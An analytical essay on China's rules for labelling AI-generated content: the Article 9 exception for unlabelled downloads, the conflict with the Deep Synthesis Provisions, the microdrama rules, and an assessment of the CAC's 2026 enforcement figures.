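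This is a weak explanation for unlabelled videos inside China. The labelling rules cover services offered there, so a developer can label clips for Chinese users and leave foreign users' clips unmarked. Foreign demand should therefore lead to different versions of a product and need not affect labelling in China. OCPL reports that ByteDance's overseas Seedance 2.0 service gives users unmarked output by default. Some of that output may end up in China, because Chinese users can reach the service through a virtual private network. But ChinaTalk's point about creative freedom seems to be more about what a video is allowed to show than about whether it carries a label.

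### Clips that mock foreign rivals

ChinaTalk also thinks that Beijing does not mind AI clips that make other countries look bad. Its examples include videos about frustrated applicants for US work visas, supposed live footage of US soldiers arresting the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and overweight Americans struggling with factory work after Donald Trump's tariffs. The factory clips also feature in The Ankler's *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers*, which warns the American film industry about AI's power to produce propaganda.

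If officials make an exception for these clips, the clips should stay online longer than equally misleading ones about China. ChinaTalk shows that the clips circulated, but it doesn't compare how long the two kinds stayed online. Political favour seems unnecessary as an explanation, because ChinaTalk's other examples include an unlabelled video of an ancient town, which gives nobody a diplomatic advantage. The Maduro clip is the most worrying example because viewers could easily mistake it for news.

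Tolerating such clips is different from making them. ChinaTalk mentions reports that Chinese state actors have experimented with deepfake newsreaders to spread pro-China and anti-US messages in local languages. It also mentions multilingual AI hosts that sell products across borders around the clock. But it found only a few documented cases, "with no sign of widespread adoption". This part of the argument therefore suggests a possible motive but can't explain the mass of unlabelled video that ordinary users see.

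### Tolerance or weak capacity

ChinaTalk's best reason to suspect that the authorities tolerate unlabelled AI videos is that they can keep Mao jokes offline. But the two tasks are quite different. A censor looking for Mao has to recognise a face, while a platform looking for unlabelled AI content has to work out how someone made a picture that may look ordinary. Clips from foreign generators also lack the Chinese metadata that would help. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real one. Videos that mix real and AI-generated elements, such as the real hill under artificial clouds, pose the same sort of problem.

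Platforms also mistakenly flag human-made work as possible AI content. Qian describes digital artists who livestream themselves at work because platforms keep flagging their pictures. A platform that had decided not to enforce the rules would have no reason to do this, so these errors point to poor detection.

Some failures are harder to excuse. The account name "Mimi Loves AI" is reason enough to suspect that a video is AI-generated, even without a detector. But Xiaohongshu receives over 9 million posts a day, and perhaps no employee saw that video.

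Complaints would be better evidence, because an agency that has received one can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. ChinaTalk's February roundup describes an investigation by a feminist group, 自由娜拉NORA, which found that people could easily get around Doubao's restrictions and make deepfake pornography. The group said it had complained to the CAC repeatedly and never received a response. The case concerned sexual images, not missing labels, but it involved a ByteDance product in the same month as the Seedance 2.0 launch. The CAC may have been indifferent or overwhelmed.

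The same roundup makes deliberate tolerance look less likely. ChinaTalk writes that the removals, though tiny compared with daily uploads, signal that the CAC is annoyed that its labelling rules "are not being enforced". It also describes a government that is "speaking in several registers at once". The CAC then acted against three ByteDance services in April, and by September its latest campaign had removed 5.61 million items of various kinds, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). If any officials in Beijing are content with unlabelled video, they may be those responsible for growth rather than those at the internet regulator.

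Qian thinks regulators mainly try to keep violations within a tolerable range and use repeated campaigns to remind companies that they are being watched. If so, enforcement would look lax most of the time and severe during the campaigns.

To tell whether violations are tolerated or just hard to detect, one would have to look at those that are easy to detect. Poor detectors would not explain a platform ignoring an intact AIGC field or a generation service never adding the required labels. People scrolling through a feed cannot see either violation, which is the main limit of the evidence that ChinaTalk, Zhang and Qian collected.

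### What the labels are for

Irene Zhang questioned the purpose of labelling as well as its enforcement. She wrote in ChinaTalk that AI content had become so pervasive by the end of 2025 that it was time to ask whether labelling protected users from misinformation and built trust, or was "a stopgap measure that lets platforms evade responsibility".

To illustrate her worry, suppose a fake video of a bank run spreads on Weibo beside a small notice that it may be AI-generated. Weibo has met its labelling duty and keeps the traffic, while viewers who overlook the notice still believe the video. If the uploader didn't declare that it was AI-generated, Weibo can also blame the uploader. Other Chinese rules still require platforms to deal with illegal content, so a notice is not a complete defence, but it is an easy way for a platform to show that it has done something.

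In March 2026, a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for posting AI-generated videos which claimed that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the host's agency sued, and that the court ruled against the user partly because the user had not labelled the videos. The ruling gives uploaders good reason to worry, and the duty to label helped someone harmed by a false video. But the uploader had to pay, so the case does not settle Zhang's doubt about platforms.

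Chinese legal experts describe the purpose somewhat differently. In the same article, the lawyer Li Ya calls labelling a key step towards a full chain of accountability. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* that the Measures are meant to limit false and harmful information without spoiling the user's experience, and to make content easier to trace. If tracing is also a goal, the rules could partly succeed even when viewers see no label, as long as the metadata survives. That would not help viewers like the ChinaTalk writer's mother, who only wants to know whether the town is real.

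## The argument that the rules permit downloads without a visible label

Article 9 of the Labelling Measures allows a generation service to give a user a file without a visible label if it has first made the user responsible for labelling it. The service must also keep a record of who received the file. A company that followed this procedure could advertise unlabelled downloads and still comply with the Measures. ChinaTalk, by contrast, took ByteDance's watermark-free videos as a sign that the labelling rules were failing.

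The exception in Article 9 can't explain the unlabelled videos that ChinaTalk's writers saw in their feeds. It only allows the service to give a user an unlabelled video, which the user must still label before publishing. ByteDance might therefore be following the rules even if users who post the videos without labels are breaking them.

### How a user gets an unlabelled file

Under Article 9, the user has to ask for content without a visible label. The verb is 申请, "to apply". The CAC was slightly more emphatic in the answers it published with the Measures. Asked how people could lawfully obtain such content, it described users who "actively request" it (主动要求). Geopolitechs printed the answers in Chinese and English, but its English version omits "actively". The word matters when a service gives unlabelled files to people who never asked for them.

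The service must then make clear in its user agreement that the user has to label the content and is responsible for how they use it. The Chinese text puts this step before the service provides the content, so sending the terms afterwards would not meet the condition. Article 8 also requires services to prompt users to read the labelling terms carefully. A cautious service would show the terms next to the download button, although Article 9 doesn't specify where they should appear.

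Once the terms are in place, the service "may" supply the file. The user has no right to it, so the service can refuse or offer the option only to certain customers.

The service must keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. If a user downloads an unlabelled clip on 1 March and posts it on 15 September, the service may already have deleted the record that Article 9 required. The embedded label would still contain the service's name and the clip's number, but the service might no longer know who had received it.

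The CAC said it created the exception with practical uses of AI content in mind, in response to public concerns and industry needs. OCPL describes it as an exemption for legitimate professional or commercial use, but Article 9 doesn't limit it to those uses. An individual can use the same procedure as a film studio, and the service doesn't have to ask either of them for a reason.

The CAC also set two conditions in its answer. The service must not break other laws or regulations by supplying the file, and the user must declare the content as AI-generated and add a visible label before publishing it.

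Bond and Ren (2025), in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, explain the arrangement as a matter of contract. If a user dislikes the look of the standard label, for example, the service can agree to leave it out, provided the user takes on the labelling duty. They can agree to omit only the visible label, because Article 9 does not mention the embedded one. The service must still write the AIGC field into the file's metadata, so a lawful "watermark-free" video from a Chinese service still carries a label that viewers can't see.

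The user's duty doesn't depend entirely on the contract, because Article 10 applies to anyone who publishes AI content online, whether or not they have a contract with the company that generated it. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) go further, arguing that users ordinarily have to label such content and check its accuracy as part of a general duty not to endanger others.

### A studio that labels its finished film

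Suppose an advertising studio makes a 30-second commercial for a tea company from six five-second Jimeng clips. If every clip had the ordinary visible label, "AI生成" would appear in the corner for at least the first two seconds of each one. The label would appear six times in the commercial, for at least 12 seconds in total.

If the studio cut out the labelled frames, it would risk breaking Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which bans removing labels and does not mention malice. Article 9 lets the studio ask for unlabelled clips instead, provided it accepts the terms and Jimeng records it as the recipient. The studio can then edit the clips and put one notice at the start of the finished commercial, which is clearer to viewers than six flickering ones.

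The embedded labels may be lost in editing. Each clip has its own AIGC field, but editing programs often omit the source clips' metadata when they export a new file. The studio probably hasn't deleted anything "maliciously", and it isn't a generation service, because it doesn't offer AI generation to the public. It therefore doesn't seem to have to write a new AIGC field. When it uploads the commercial to Douyin, the platform depends on the studio's declaration and the notice in the picture.

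Article 10 requires the studio to declare that the content is AI-generated and to label it with the platform's labelling function. In its answer, the CAC mentions a declaration and a visible label but doesn't say whether the platform's notice is enough. A studio that uses Douyin's function and also puts "AI生成" in the opening frames should be safe either way.

The arrangement is weaker if the studio sends the commercial to the tea company, which then posts it. Article 10 now applies to the tea company as the user that publishes the content, but the company never saw Jimeng's terms, and Jimeng's logs contain only the studio's name. If the studio forgot the notice and didn't mention the AI clips, the tea company might believe that a film crew had shot everything. The Measures do not expressly require the studio to pass the information on, so a careful client would require this in its contract.

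The rules have a further gap if the commercial runs on a screen in a shopping centre, because Article 10 covers publication through online services. The CAC's answer refers more broadly to publishing and spreading content to the public, but an official's explanation can't easily extend an article beyond its wording.

### A user who posts the clip undeclared

Suppose the user in Shanghai asks Jimeng for the flooded metro clip without a visible label, accepts the terms and posts it on Weibo as real news.

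If the file is unchanged, the exception does little harm because Weibo should still read the metadata and warn viewers, but the user has broken Article 10.

If an editing program has discarded the metadata and Weibo detects no other sign of AI, people will see a realistic video of a disaster with no notice that it is AI-generated. The user will have broken the rules, but Jimeng will have done everything Article 9 requires, and Weibo won't clearly have broken Article 6.

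An ordinary download would still show "AI生成" in its opening frames after the metadata was lost, and both viewers and Weibo's software could notice it. A determined liar would probably crop or cut the label out, so the exception makes the most difference with careless users, who would leave an existing label in place but forget to add one themselves.

Article 10's bans on maliciously removing labels and on supplying tools to do so also still apply. A user who deliberately wipes the AIGC field can't use Jimeng's agreement to omit the visible label as a defence. In the article that Geopolitechs translated, the CAC's Yu Yonghe promised firm action against people who provide removal tools. A Doubao picture from a seller's "magic tool" may look identical to one that Doubao supplied under Article 9, but the lawful one comes with an agreement and a record of the recipient.

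China can punish a user for a false story whether or not it is labelled. Geopolitechs describes a case from before the Labelling Measures took effect. On 10 March 2025, a man named Xu used an app's AI function to write a rumour that a top celebrity had gambled away a fortune. Four days later the police announced the result of their investigation, and Xu received eight days of administrative detention.

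The Beijing court that ruled on the videos about a dead livestreaming host said users must verify AI-generated content before they publish it, as China Daily reported in July 2026. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said AI generation did not excuse people from responsibility for what they published.

This fits how Article 9 divides the duties, but the case did not test the article. China Daily doesn't mention which service made the videos or whether they originally had labels. The missing label may not have decided the outcome either, since the false claims could have damaged the agency's reputation even if the videos had been clearly labelled as AI-generated. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a paper in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, finds it legally difficult to connect a breach of the labelling duty with liability for harm caused by AI content. It argues against giving labels too large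 a role in such disputes.

A lawsuit also needs someone who has suffered harm and is willing to sue. The host's agency had an obvious interest in suing, but people who briefly believed that a metro station had flooded probably wouldn't bother.

### Whether a subscription or a setting counts as a request

Article 9 doesn't define a request. Bond and Ren write that the user can "apply" to the service, and HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025) summarises the rule similarly, but neither discusses what form the application must take. The form matters because few companies will want staff to review a written request from every customer who wants a file without a label.

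Omitting the visible label is hardest to defend when it is the default setting. If every download comes without a visible label unless the user switches labels on, most users have not asked for the label to be left out. Article 4's ordinary rule that downloaded files contain a visible label would then apply only to people who chose it. A pre-ticked box would have much the same problem.

A switch that is off by default is much better. A button seems to meet every condition in Article 9 if it reads "download without the AI label", opens a short statement of the user's duties and records the user's acceptance. "Apply" may sound more formal than pressing a button, but the Measures don't require a written application or a decision by staff.

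A button labelled "remove watermark" could still cause problems, because a user who selects it may only want to remove the logo. If the service also removes the AI notice, it does more than the user knowingly requested. The service's terms would also have to cover labelling duties as well as the use of its brand.

The rules are less clear about paid plans. OCPL reports that Jimeng watermarks free users' output and offers paying subscribers unmarked versions. Article 9 doesn't forbid a fee, but OCPL points out that the rules don't set any pricing model for unmarked output and that nobody knows how much companies earn from the exception.

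But buying a subscription and requesting an unlabelled file are different acts. Some customers may read the terms and subscribe specifically to get unlabelled videos, while others may subscribe for faster generation and then find that the labels have disappeared. For the latter, this is much like having unlabelled downloads by default. The service could fix this by leaving labels on for subscribers until they choose to turn them off. Article 9 doesn't require a new application for every file, so one informed choice might cover later downloads.

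Payment helps the authorities somewhat because it leaves another record of who the customer is. But it is a poor way to tell why someone wants a download without a visible label, because a fraudster can afford a subscription. Charging also gives the service a commercial reason to make the label on free downloads more intrusive than the Labelling Standard requires.

Bond and Ren note that the Standard's definition of a generation service includes companies that use AI through a programming interface to offer generation to the public. If a start-up obtains unlabelled clips from ByteDance's cloud and supplies them through its own video app, it is both ByteDance's customer and a generation service. It must therefore add visible labels where the rules require them, or repeat the Article 9 procedure with its own users.

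Some companies may be giving users unlabelled content without following the procedure in Article 9. OCPL writes that people have used AI companies' own watermark-removal functions to erase the companies' visible labels from images. Others found that downloading an image a different way produced an unmarked copy. OCPL leaves open whether the companies intended this. Using a general editing tool that happens to remove the label is not in itself a request under Article 9, and the company may have no agreement or log to show that it followed the procedure.

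### Whether the Measures can relax an older duty

There is also a legal objection to Article 9 itself. In China, national laws rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules. Normative documents, which agencies often use to explain or implement existing rules, rank below all three.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions are departmental rules, which the heads of three government bodies issued as a formal order. The Labelling Measures went out to provincial authorities with a notice. The CAC called the Measures a normative document in its published answers (Geopolitechs' English version also omits this phrase), and Yu used the same term in February 2026.

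The rank matters because Article 17 of the Provisions requires the service itself to label content that may confuse the public, with no exception for users who ask for an unlabelled file. Under Article 2, only laws and administrative regulations override the Provisions, and the Measures are neither. Nothing in the Measures gives them priority, either. Article 11 of the Measures, in the text from the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires services to comply with departmental rules when they label content. On a strict reading, Jimeng could have complied with Article 9 of the Measures when it supplied the metro clip and still broken Article 17 of the Provisions.

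However, the strict reading would make Article 9's exception almost useless. Article 4 of the Measures requires visible labels only for the content that Article 17 covers. A service doesn't need an exception to supply a cartoon of a singing teapot without a visible label if the cartoon never needed one. The exception is useful mainly for realistic content, and the strict reading would forbid using it there.

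The CAC's answer suggests a way to reconcile Article 9 with Article 17. It said that Article 4 ensures that content has a visible label "when facing the public" (面向公众时). A file that only the studio can see has not yet confused the public, and the studio must label the film before anyone else watches it. On this view, Article 9 changes who adds the label and when, and the public still gets the notice that Article 17 was meant to provide. This is probably the better reading, because the three bodies that issued the Provisions also helped issue the Measures, and they are unlikely to have written an exception that their own earlier rules made useless.

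This argument is incomplete because Article 17 puts the duty to label on the service, while Article 9 lets the service rely on a user's promise. If the user breaks that promise, someone harmed by an unlabelled fake could argue in court that the service should have labelled it whatever the user agreement said. The court might give the higher-ranking rule more weight than the CAC's explanation.

Lawyers who advise companies don't seem troubled by the conflict of rank. Bond and Ren and HSF Kramer both present the exception as usable without discussing the conflict. A 2026 overview of China's AI rules by Han Kun Law Offices, a large Chinese firm, covers the visible and embedded labels without mentioning Article 9. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises the Measures for overlapping duties, inconsistent standards and a lack of remedies, but favours allowing exceptions as technology develops.

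HSF Kramer points out that the Measures contain no penalties of their own; Article 13 leaves those to other laws and rules. A regulator that wanted to punish a service for supplying an unlabelled file might therefore have to rely on the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which lack the exception. That would be awkward for the CAC, which had told companies how to supply such files lawfully. ByteDance had little reason to fear punishment for using Article 9, provided it met the conditions.

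### The notice that microdramas must carry

Microdramas are an obvious use for unlabelled clips, since producers join many short shots into each episode. China released 430,000 microdramas between January and August 2026, 13 times as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026).

According to Beijing News' *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026), the broadcasting regulator's September rules define a microdrama as a series with episodes under 20 minutes long. A producer can still obtain unlabelled clips under Article 9, but every finished episode of an AI-made series must carry the compulsory notice.

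The June draft placed the duty on both the producer and the organisation that shows the series, according to the business news site TMTPost (2026). This would close the gap in the tea company example, where the company that posted the commercial might not have known how the studio made it. A platform that shared the duty would have good reason to ask producers about their use of AI.

The microdrama rules appear to be stricter than the Measures, and should take priority over them as special rules for one activity. As 香港中通社 summarised the requirement, it applies whether or not the content might confuse anyone, so a series about the singing teapot would need a notice in every episode. It is less clear how much AI a series must contain to count as AI-made. A drama with human actors and one generated skyline could be hard to classify.

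Microdramas also get more checks before they reach the public. The rules sort them into three classes, partly by budget and subject, under a system of filing and licensing. *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas* (Jiang, 2026) reported that in November the regulator told platforms to review all microdramas before release and to have people check all of the content. A reviewer who knows that a series is AI-made can easily see whether an episode has its notice. Nobody has to do a similar check when an ordinary user posts a clip obtained under Article 9, so the public depends on that user keeping the promise in the agreement, unless the platform notices that the label is missing.

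## The regulator's case that enforcement is working

The CAC relies on platforms to notice when a user posts an AI video without the label they agreed to add, and it runs repeated campaigns to keep platforms checking. The official view in early 2026 was that this was going well, that the companies that generate AI content had made labels routine, and that the authorities could now concentrate on people who evaded them. If so, the removals that puzzled ChinaTalk showed that the rules were working.

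This argument appeared in parts over eleven days in February. A CAC official explained the reasons for the labels, the state news agency published figures on how many items had them, and then the CAC announced its removals.

### Labels as routine

In the 2 February article that Geopolitechs translated, the CAC's Yu Yonghe argued that labelling had given regulators workable rules for some old problems: identifying which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. This standard of success mostly reflects what administrators need, and labels can meet it even if no viewer notices them.

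Xinhua reported on 11 February that in the first four months of the rules, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Yiyan and other large generation services had attached labels to more than 150 billion items. Leading social media platforms had put prominent notices on more than 220 million. Xinhua also cited a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which said that investigators in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news had traced those responsible in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72.

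The 150 billion figure is less impressive than it looks. It covers text, images, audio and video together, and Xinhua does not break it down. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. Spread over the 122 days from September to December, the labelled items come to

150 billion ÷ 122 days ÷ 515 million people ≈ 2.4 items per person per day.

That is about what one would expect if every chatbot answer counted as an item, so most of the 150 billion are probably replies that one person read in a chat window, knowing that a machine had written them. The figure suggests that the big services built labelling into their products, which had to happen first for the rules to work. But Xinhua doesn't say how much the same services generated in total, so the labelled items could be nearly all of their output or half of it.

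The 220 million notices on social media are closer to what ChinaTalk was complaining about. They average 1.8 million a day across all the leading platforms. The generation services had labelled about 680 items for every one with a platform's notice, probably because people publish very little of what they generate. The 220 million figure also comes without a total to compare it with.

The tracing result is hard to weigh because it compares a single investigation, which may have been an easy one, with an average. However, the result is consistent with the design of the embedded label.

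A story in Xinhua's article shows the effect the authorities hoped the rules would have. Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, just before the rules took effect. Old friends rang to ask for loans. Wang said people wouldn't have believed the video a month later, since it would have needed a label. He may be right, but only if he had declared the video as AI-generated or the platform had detected it.

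### The notice of 12 February

The CAC's notice reported 13,421 penalised accounts and more than 543,000 removed items in cases where people had not declared their content as AI-generated. Li lists Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among the platforms involved, and at least one of the CAC's sample cases came from Xiaohongshu.

TechNode describes the violations as fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and false incidents that people had maliciously created with AI. The CAC told platforms to step up their inspections and urged creators to label AI material clearly.

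Among the sample cases, the "magic tool" for removing marks from Doubao pictures is probably the most useful for the CAC's argument. People would have little reason to buy it if Doubao were not marking its pictures, though the mark may be only a logo. Xinhua's reporters found a market for such tools on shopping and social media sites, where basic ones sold for 9.9 yuan (about 1.40 US dollars). The generation services were apparently attaching marks that some users wanted to remove.

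The accounts in the notice had generally done more than omit a label. Dou reports that they had used untagged AI content "to deceive and mislead the public". Someone who posted a harmless cartoon without a label would not obviously belong in this group. The 543,000 items therefore do not include all the unlabelled AI content that platforms had found, and they may include material that was illegal for other reasons.

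Reports also differ on what happened to the accounts. Li writes that the regulator ordered platforms to remove them, while TechNode says only that they were penalised. "Penalised" is the safer word, because the CAC's later notices use a term that covers both a temporary ban on posting and closure. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* describes the action as investigations into platforms, which could mislead because the announced penalties fell on account holders and the platforms carried out the removals.

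The removals average about 40 items per penalised account. This is believable for people who mass-produce AI videos, some of whom make more than 50 a week. But platforms can also delete a post without punishing whoever posted it, so the average is a poor measure of a typical offender.

TechNode gives no start date for the count, so it could cover a few weeks of intensive checks or the whole period since September. Any comparison with daily uploads depends heavily on the length of that period.

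The number was not unusually large for the CAC either. *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (MLex, 2025) reports that a campaign from April to June 2025, before labels were compulsory, removed over 960,000 items and dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign already targeted inadequate labelling, along with face-swapping and voice-cloning. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the CAC announced action on more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures. The CAC had therefore used the same method before February, though the focus on missing labels may have been new.

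### The Spring Festival campaign

On the same day, the CAC opened a month-long holiday campaign and told platforms what to remove next. Most of the campaign's targets were unrelated to labels.

Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* gives the campaign's full name as "Clear and Bright: 2026 Creating a Joyful and Harmonious Spring Festival Online Environment". Besides mass-produced AI content, holiday rumours and posts against marriage, the campaign covered displays of wealth, quarrels between celebrities' fans, fake government announcements, gambling promotions, sexual content disguised as dating posts, and fortune-telling. The AI part included invented family conflicts and classic works altered to add vulgarity or violence.

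Platforms had to set up dedicated teams for the holiday. The CAC threatened strict penalties for websites, accounts and the agencies that manage online creators. Jiang adds that the CAC told platforms to watch the places where posts are most visible, including app home screens, trending lists, pop-up alerts and comment sections.

The campaign called for most of this content to be removed even if it was labelled. For example, it covered children's cartoons that had been altered with AI to include a bloody fight, even if the opening frame carried the label "AI生成" ("AI-generated").

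The campaign's results are uncertain. The OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the Chinese authorities removed 708,000 posts and nearly 40,000 accounts. These could be interim figures from the holiday campaign. The entry doesn't name the campaign, but it dates from 7 March and describes targets consistent with it, namely low-quality AI content, misinformation and illegal activity.

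### Results from March to November

The CAC then moved on to short videos. On 21 March it reported that Douyin, Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Weibo had removed over 37,000 videos and added labels to more than 600,000 in a month, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). In May the CAC published totals for the year so far, which Yicai Global (2026) reported in English. A July report covered the first weeks after choosing a label for short videos became compulsory. The September and November reports came from separate campaigns against the misuse of AI.

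| Announced in 2026 | Period | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Labels added or corrected | What the CAC counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given | Deceptive AI content without labels, and other violations |
| 21 March | About a month | Over 37,000 | Over 3,400 | Over 600,000 | Short videos on six platforms: AI-generated, fictional or staged for marketing |
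| 12 May | Since January | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 | Not given | Staged and other non-compliant short videos |
| 10 July | Nearly two months | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 | Over 1.275 million | Short videos that broke the labelling rules, whether or not they used AI |
| 2 September | Second phase of a campaign | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Not given | Harmful AI content of many kinds |
| 6 November | "Recently" | Over 47,000 | 3,961 | Not given | AI impersonation of public figures |

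Adding these rows together would probably count some items twice. The May total of 520,000 goes back to January, so it presumably includes the 37,000 videos from the March report. It is too small to include all 543,000 items from the February notice. Either some of those items were not short videos, or platforms had removed some of them before January, or the CAC kept the two counts separate. The September and November totals could also overlap, since both include the impersonation of public figures.

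The May total mostly covers staged videos. China Daily gives the Chinese wording, which translates as "falsely staged and other non-compliant short videos". The CAC's count includes videos made without AI, such as one of an actor pretending to be a beggar.

The July report has the same problem. The sample cases in the Chinese text, which Xinhua published, involve accounts that acted out invented stories without labelling them as fiction. The stories included a disabled wife who was pregnant again, a single father delivering takeaway meals with his small child, and a Bentley driver rescuing an abandoned newly-wed on a motorway. The CAC had the accounts closed or banned them from posting, but it does not describe any of the stories as AI-generated.

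So the 1.275 million added or corrected labels may largely be "fictional" notices on human-made sketches. They may also cover fewer than 1.275 million videos, because the figure in the Chinese text is a count of corrections, and a platform could correct the same video twice. MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026) instead refers to more than 1.27 million videos.

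The September total is by far the largest, and it reveals the least about labels. The CAC's text, in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), sorts its sample cases into seven groups:

- crude AI remakes of classics such as *Journey to the West*
- false information, including fake disasters and rescues
- impersonation with swapped faces and voices
- violent or vulgar material
- content that harms children
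- software that runs fake accounts for paid commenters
- apps whose AI characters produced pornographic or otherwise harmful material

None of the groups is about missing labels. The notice mentions labels only when it credits Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Yiyan with applying the labelling requirements more firmly, and it doesn't say what the four services had changed.

In Xinhua's November report, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), the offence is again deception. Accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu used celebrities' faces and cloned voices to sell products, and two WeChat accounts spread false rumours that public figures had Alzheimer's disease. Many of these posts probably lacked labels too, but the CAC does not mention missing labels.

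Secondary reports often present such mixed totals as AI totals. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) attributes all 98,000 removals to AI in its title, but its text refers to "AI-generated videos and other content". The entry is dated 2 May, and on 12 May the CAC put its total for short videos since January at 68,000 accounts, so the two figures must cover different things.

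The February notice is therefore still the best evidence of action specifically against unlabelled AI content, but it is also one of the least detailed.

### Whether the campaigns form stages

The order of events gives some support to the idea that enforcement came in stages. Generation services added labels in late 2025. The CAC then acted against individuals who deceived others and sellers of label-removal tools in February, and against three of ByteDance's services in late April, as Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported. By September, according to 中国网, the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were spot-checking and retesting apps they had already accepted. The notice doesn't state whether those tests included labels, but the testing goes further than the paperwork check that the Labelling Measures require.

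The short-video rules are a better test of whether the CAC is following a plan, because it announced them in advance and acted on them within a few months. A series of actions can look planned afterwards even if it wasn't. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced plans to standardise short video content labelling* dates the plan for a compulsory choice of label to 21 March, when the CAC also promised to set timelines and inspect the results. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* records that the CAC extended the system across the country on 12 May. The CAC published the first results in July.

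The follow-up was uneven. In its July report, the CAC said local regulators had summoned some small and medium-sized platforms that had not applied the rules properly. That description doesn't cover JD.com and Baidu, two large companies whose services had let CCTV News post without choosing a label. The CAC may have dealt with them privately.

The figures also show that platforms corrected far more content than they removed. In the March report, they labelled about 16 videos for each one they took down, and in the July report they made about five corrections for each removal. This is sensible if the aim is to get labels onto videos, since someone who forgot to add a label doesn't need the same treatment as a fraudster. Removals alone therefore understate how much work the platforms did.

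Removals rose from about 37,000 in a month to about 120,000 a month between the March and July reports, but that rise alone doesn't show progress. If a platform checks 1% of its videos in March and 3% in June, its removals will triple even if uploaders behave exactly as before. They would also triple if the platform checked the same share and uploaders broke the rules three times as often. A successful campaign should eventually make removals fall because there would be less to find, but removals also fall when a platform stops checking.

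The companies that have to comply supply the totals, and their regulator publishes them. Both have reason to prefer large numbers. The figures may still be accurate, but a platform under pressure to show results can raise its count by targeting the videos that are easiest to find.

### The comparison with daily uploads

ChinaTalk tested the February number by setting it against the roughly 34 million videos that people post on TikTok each day and 100 million across Meta's services. The essay concluded that the removals amount to "well under 1% of a single day's output". The percentages are

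543,000 ÷ 34 million ≈ 1.6% of a day on TikTok,

543,000 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.5% of a day on Meta, and

543,000 ÷ 134 million ≈ 0.4% of a day on both.

ChinaTalk's phrase therefore holds for Meta and for the combined total, but not for TikTok alone.

The comparison shows that half a million is a small number on the modern internet, but it does not measure enforcement, because the CAC removed nothing from TikTok or Meta. TikTok does not operate in mainland China, and the authorities block Facebook and Instagram, so uploads to those platforms do not indicate how well Weibo follows Chinese rules.

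Douyin's daily uploads would also be the wrong total, because most videos on any platform are not violations. If people post 10 million videos in a day and 5,000 of them are unlabelled AI fakes, a platform that removes every fake removes 0.05% of the total. Its perfect enforcement would look ineffective by ChinaTalk's measure.

The periods don't match either, because ChinaTalk divides a total for an unknown number of days by one day's uploads. This makes the CAC's removals look larger relative to uploads. If the count began on 1 September, removals would average about 3,300 a day across all the platforms, while Xiaohongshu alone receives more than 9 million posts a day. So a better comparison wouldn't necessarily make the February number look larger.

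ChinaTalk's writer partly withdraws the criticism, admitting that it may be harsh and calling the announcement mainly a signal that the CAC takes the subject seriously. That reading seems right because the CAC published named offences and sample cases alongside the totals, and it describes its later notices as warnings to others. Such a signal can work even if the authorities punish only a few people, provided that everyone else believes they could be next. The writer worries that so small a number instead makes the CAC look weak.

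### The missing figure

To settle the matter, one would need the share of AI posts on Chinese platforms that should have a label and don't. If U is the number of unlabelled posts and L the number of labelled ones, the share is

U ÷ (U + L).

Xinhua's 220 million is a rough value for L in the first four months. None of the CAC's announcements between February and November gives a value for U. The February removals provide a floor, if one assumes that all of them lacked labels and that the two counts cover similar periods:

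0.543 million ÷ 220.5 million ≈ 0.25%.

The true share must then be at least a quarter of one percent, but it could be far higher. It would be about 9% if platforms had missed another 20 million unlabelled posts, and about 48% if they had missed 200 million. The published figures are consistent with both cases, though people would judge the rules very differently in each. The platforms may not know which is closer. Jiang Yanshuang, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, told Xinhua that the technology most of them use for this work remains fragile.

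A random sample would give a much better answer. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 random Douyin posts, identify 1,000 as AI-generated and find that 200 of these have no label. They would estimate that 20% of AI-generated posts are unlabelled, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. But reviewers would be most likely to miss convincing fakes, which are the videos that most need a label. If they mistook another 100 unlabelled fakes for real footage, the true share in the sample would be 300 out of 1,100, or 27%.

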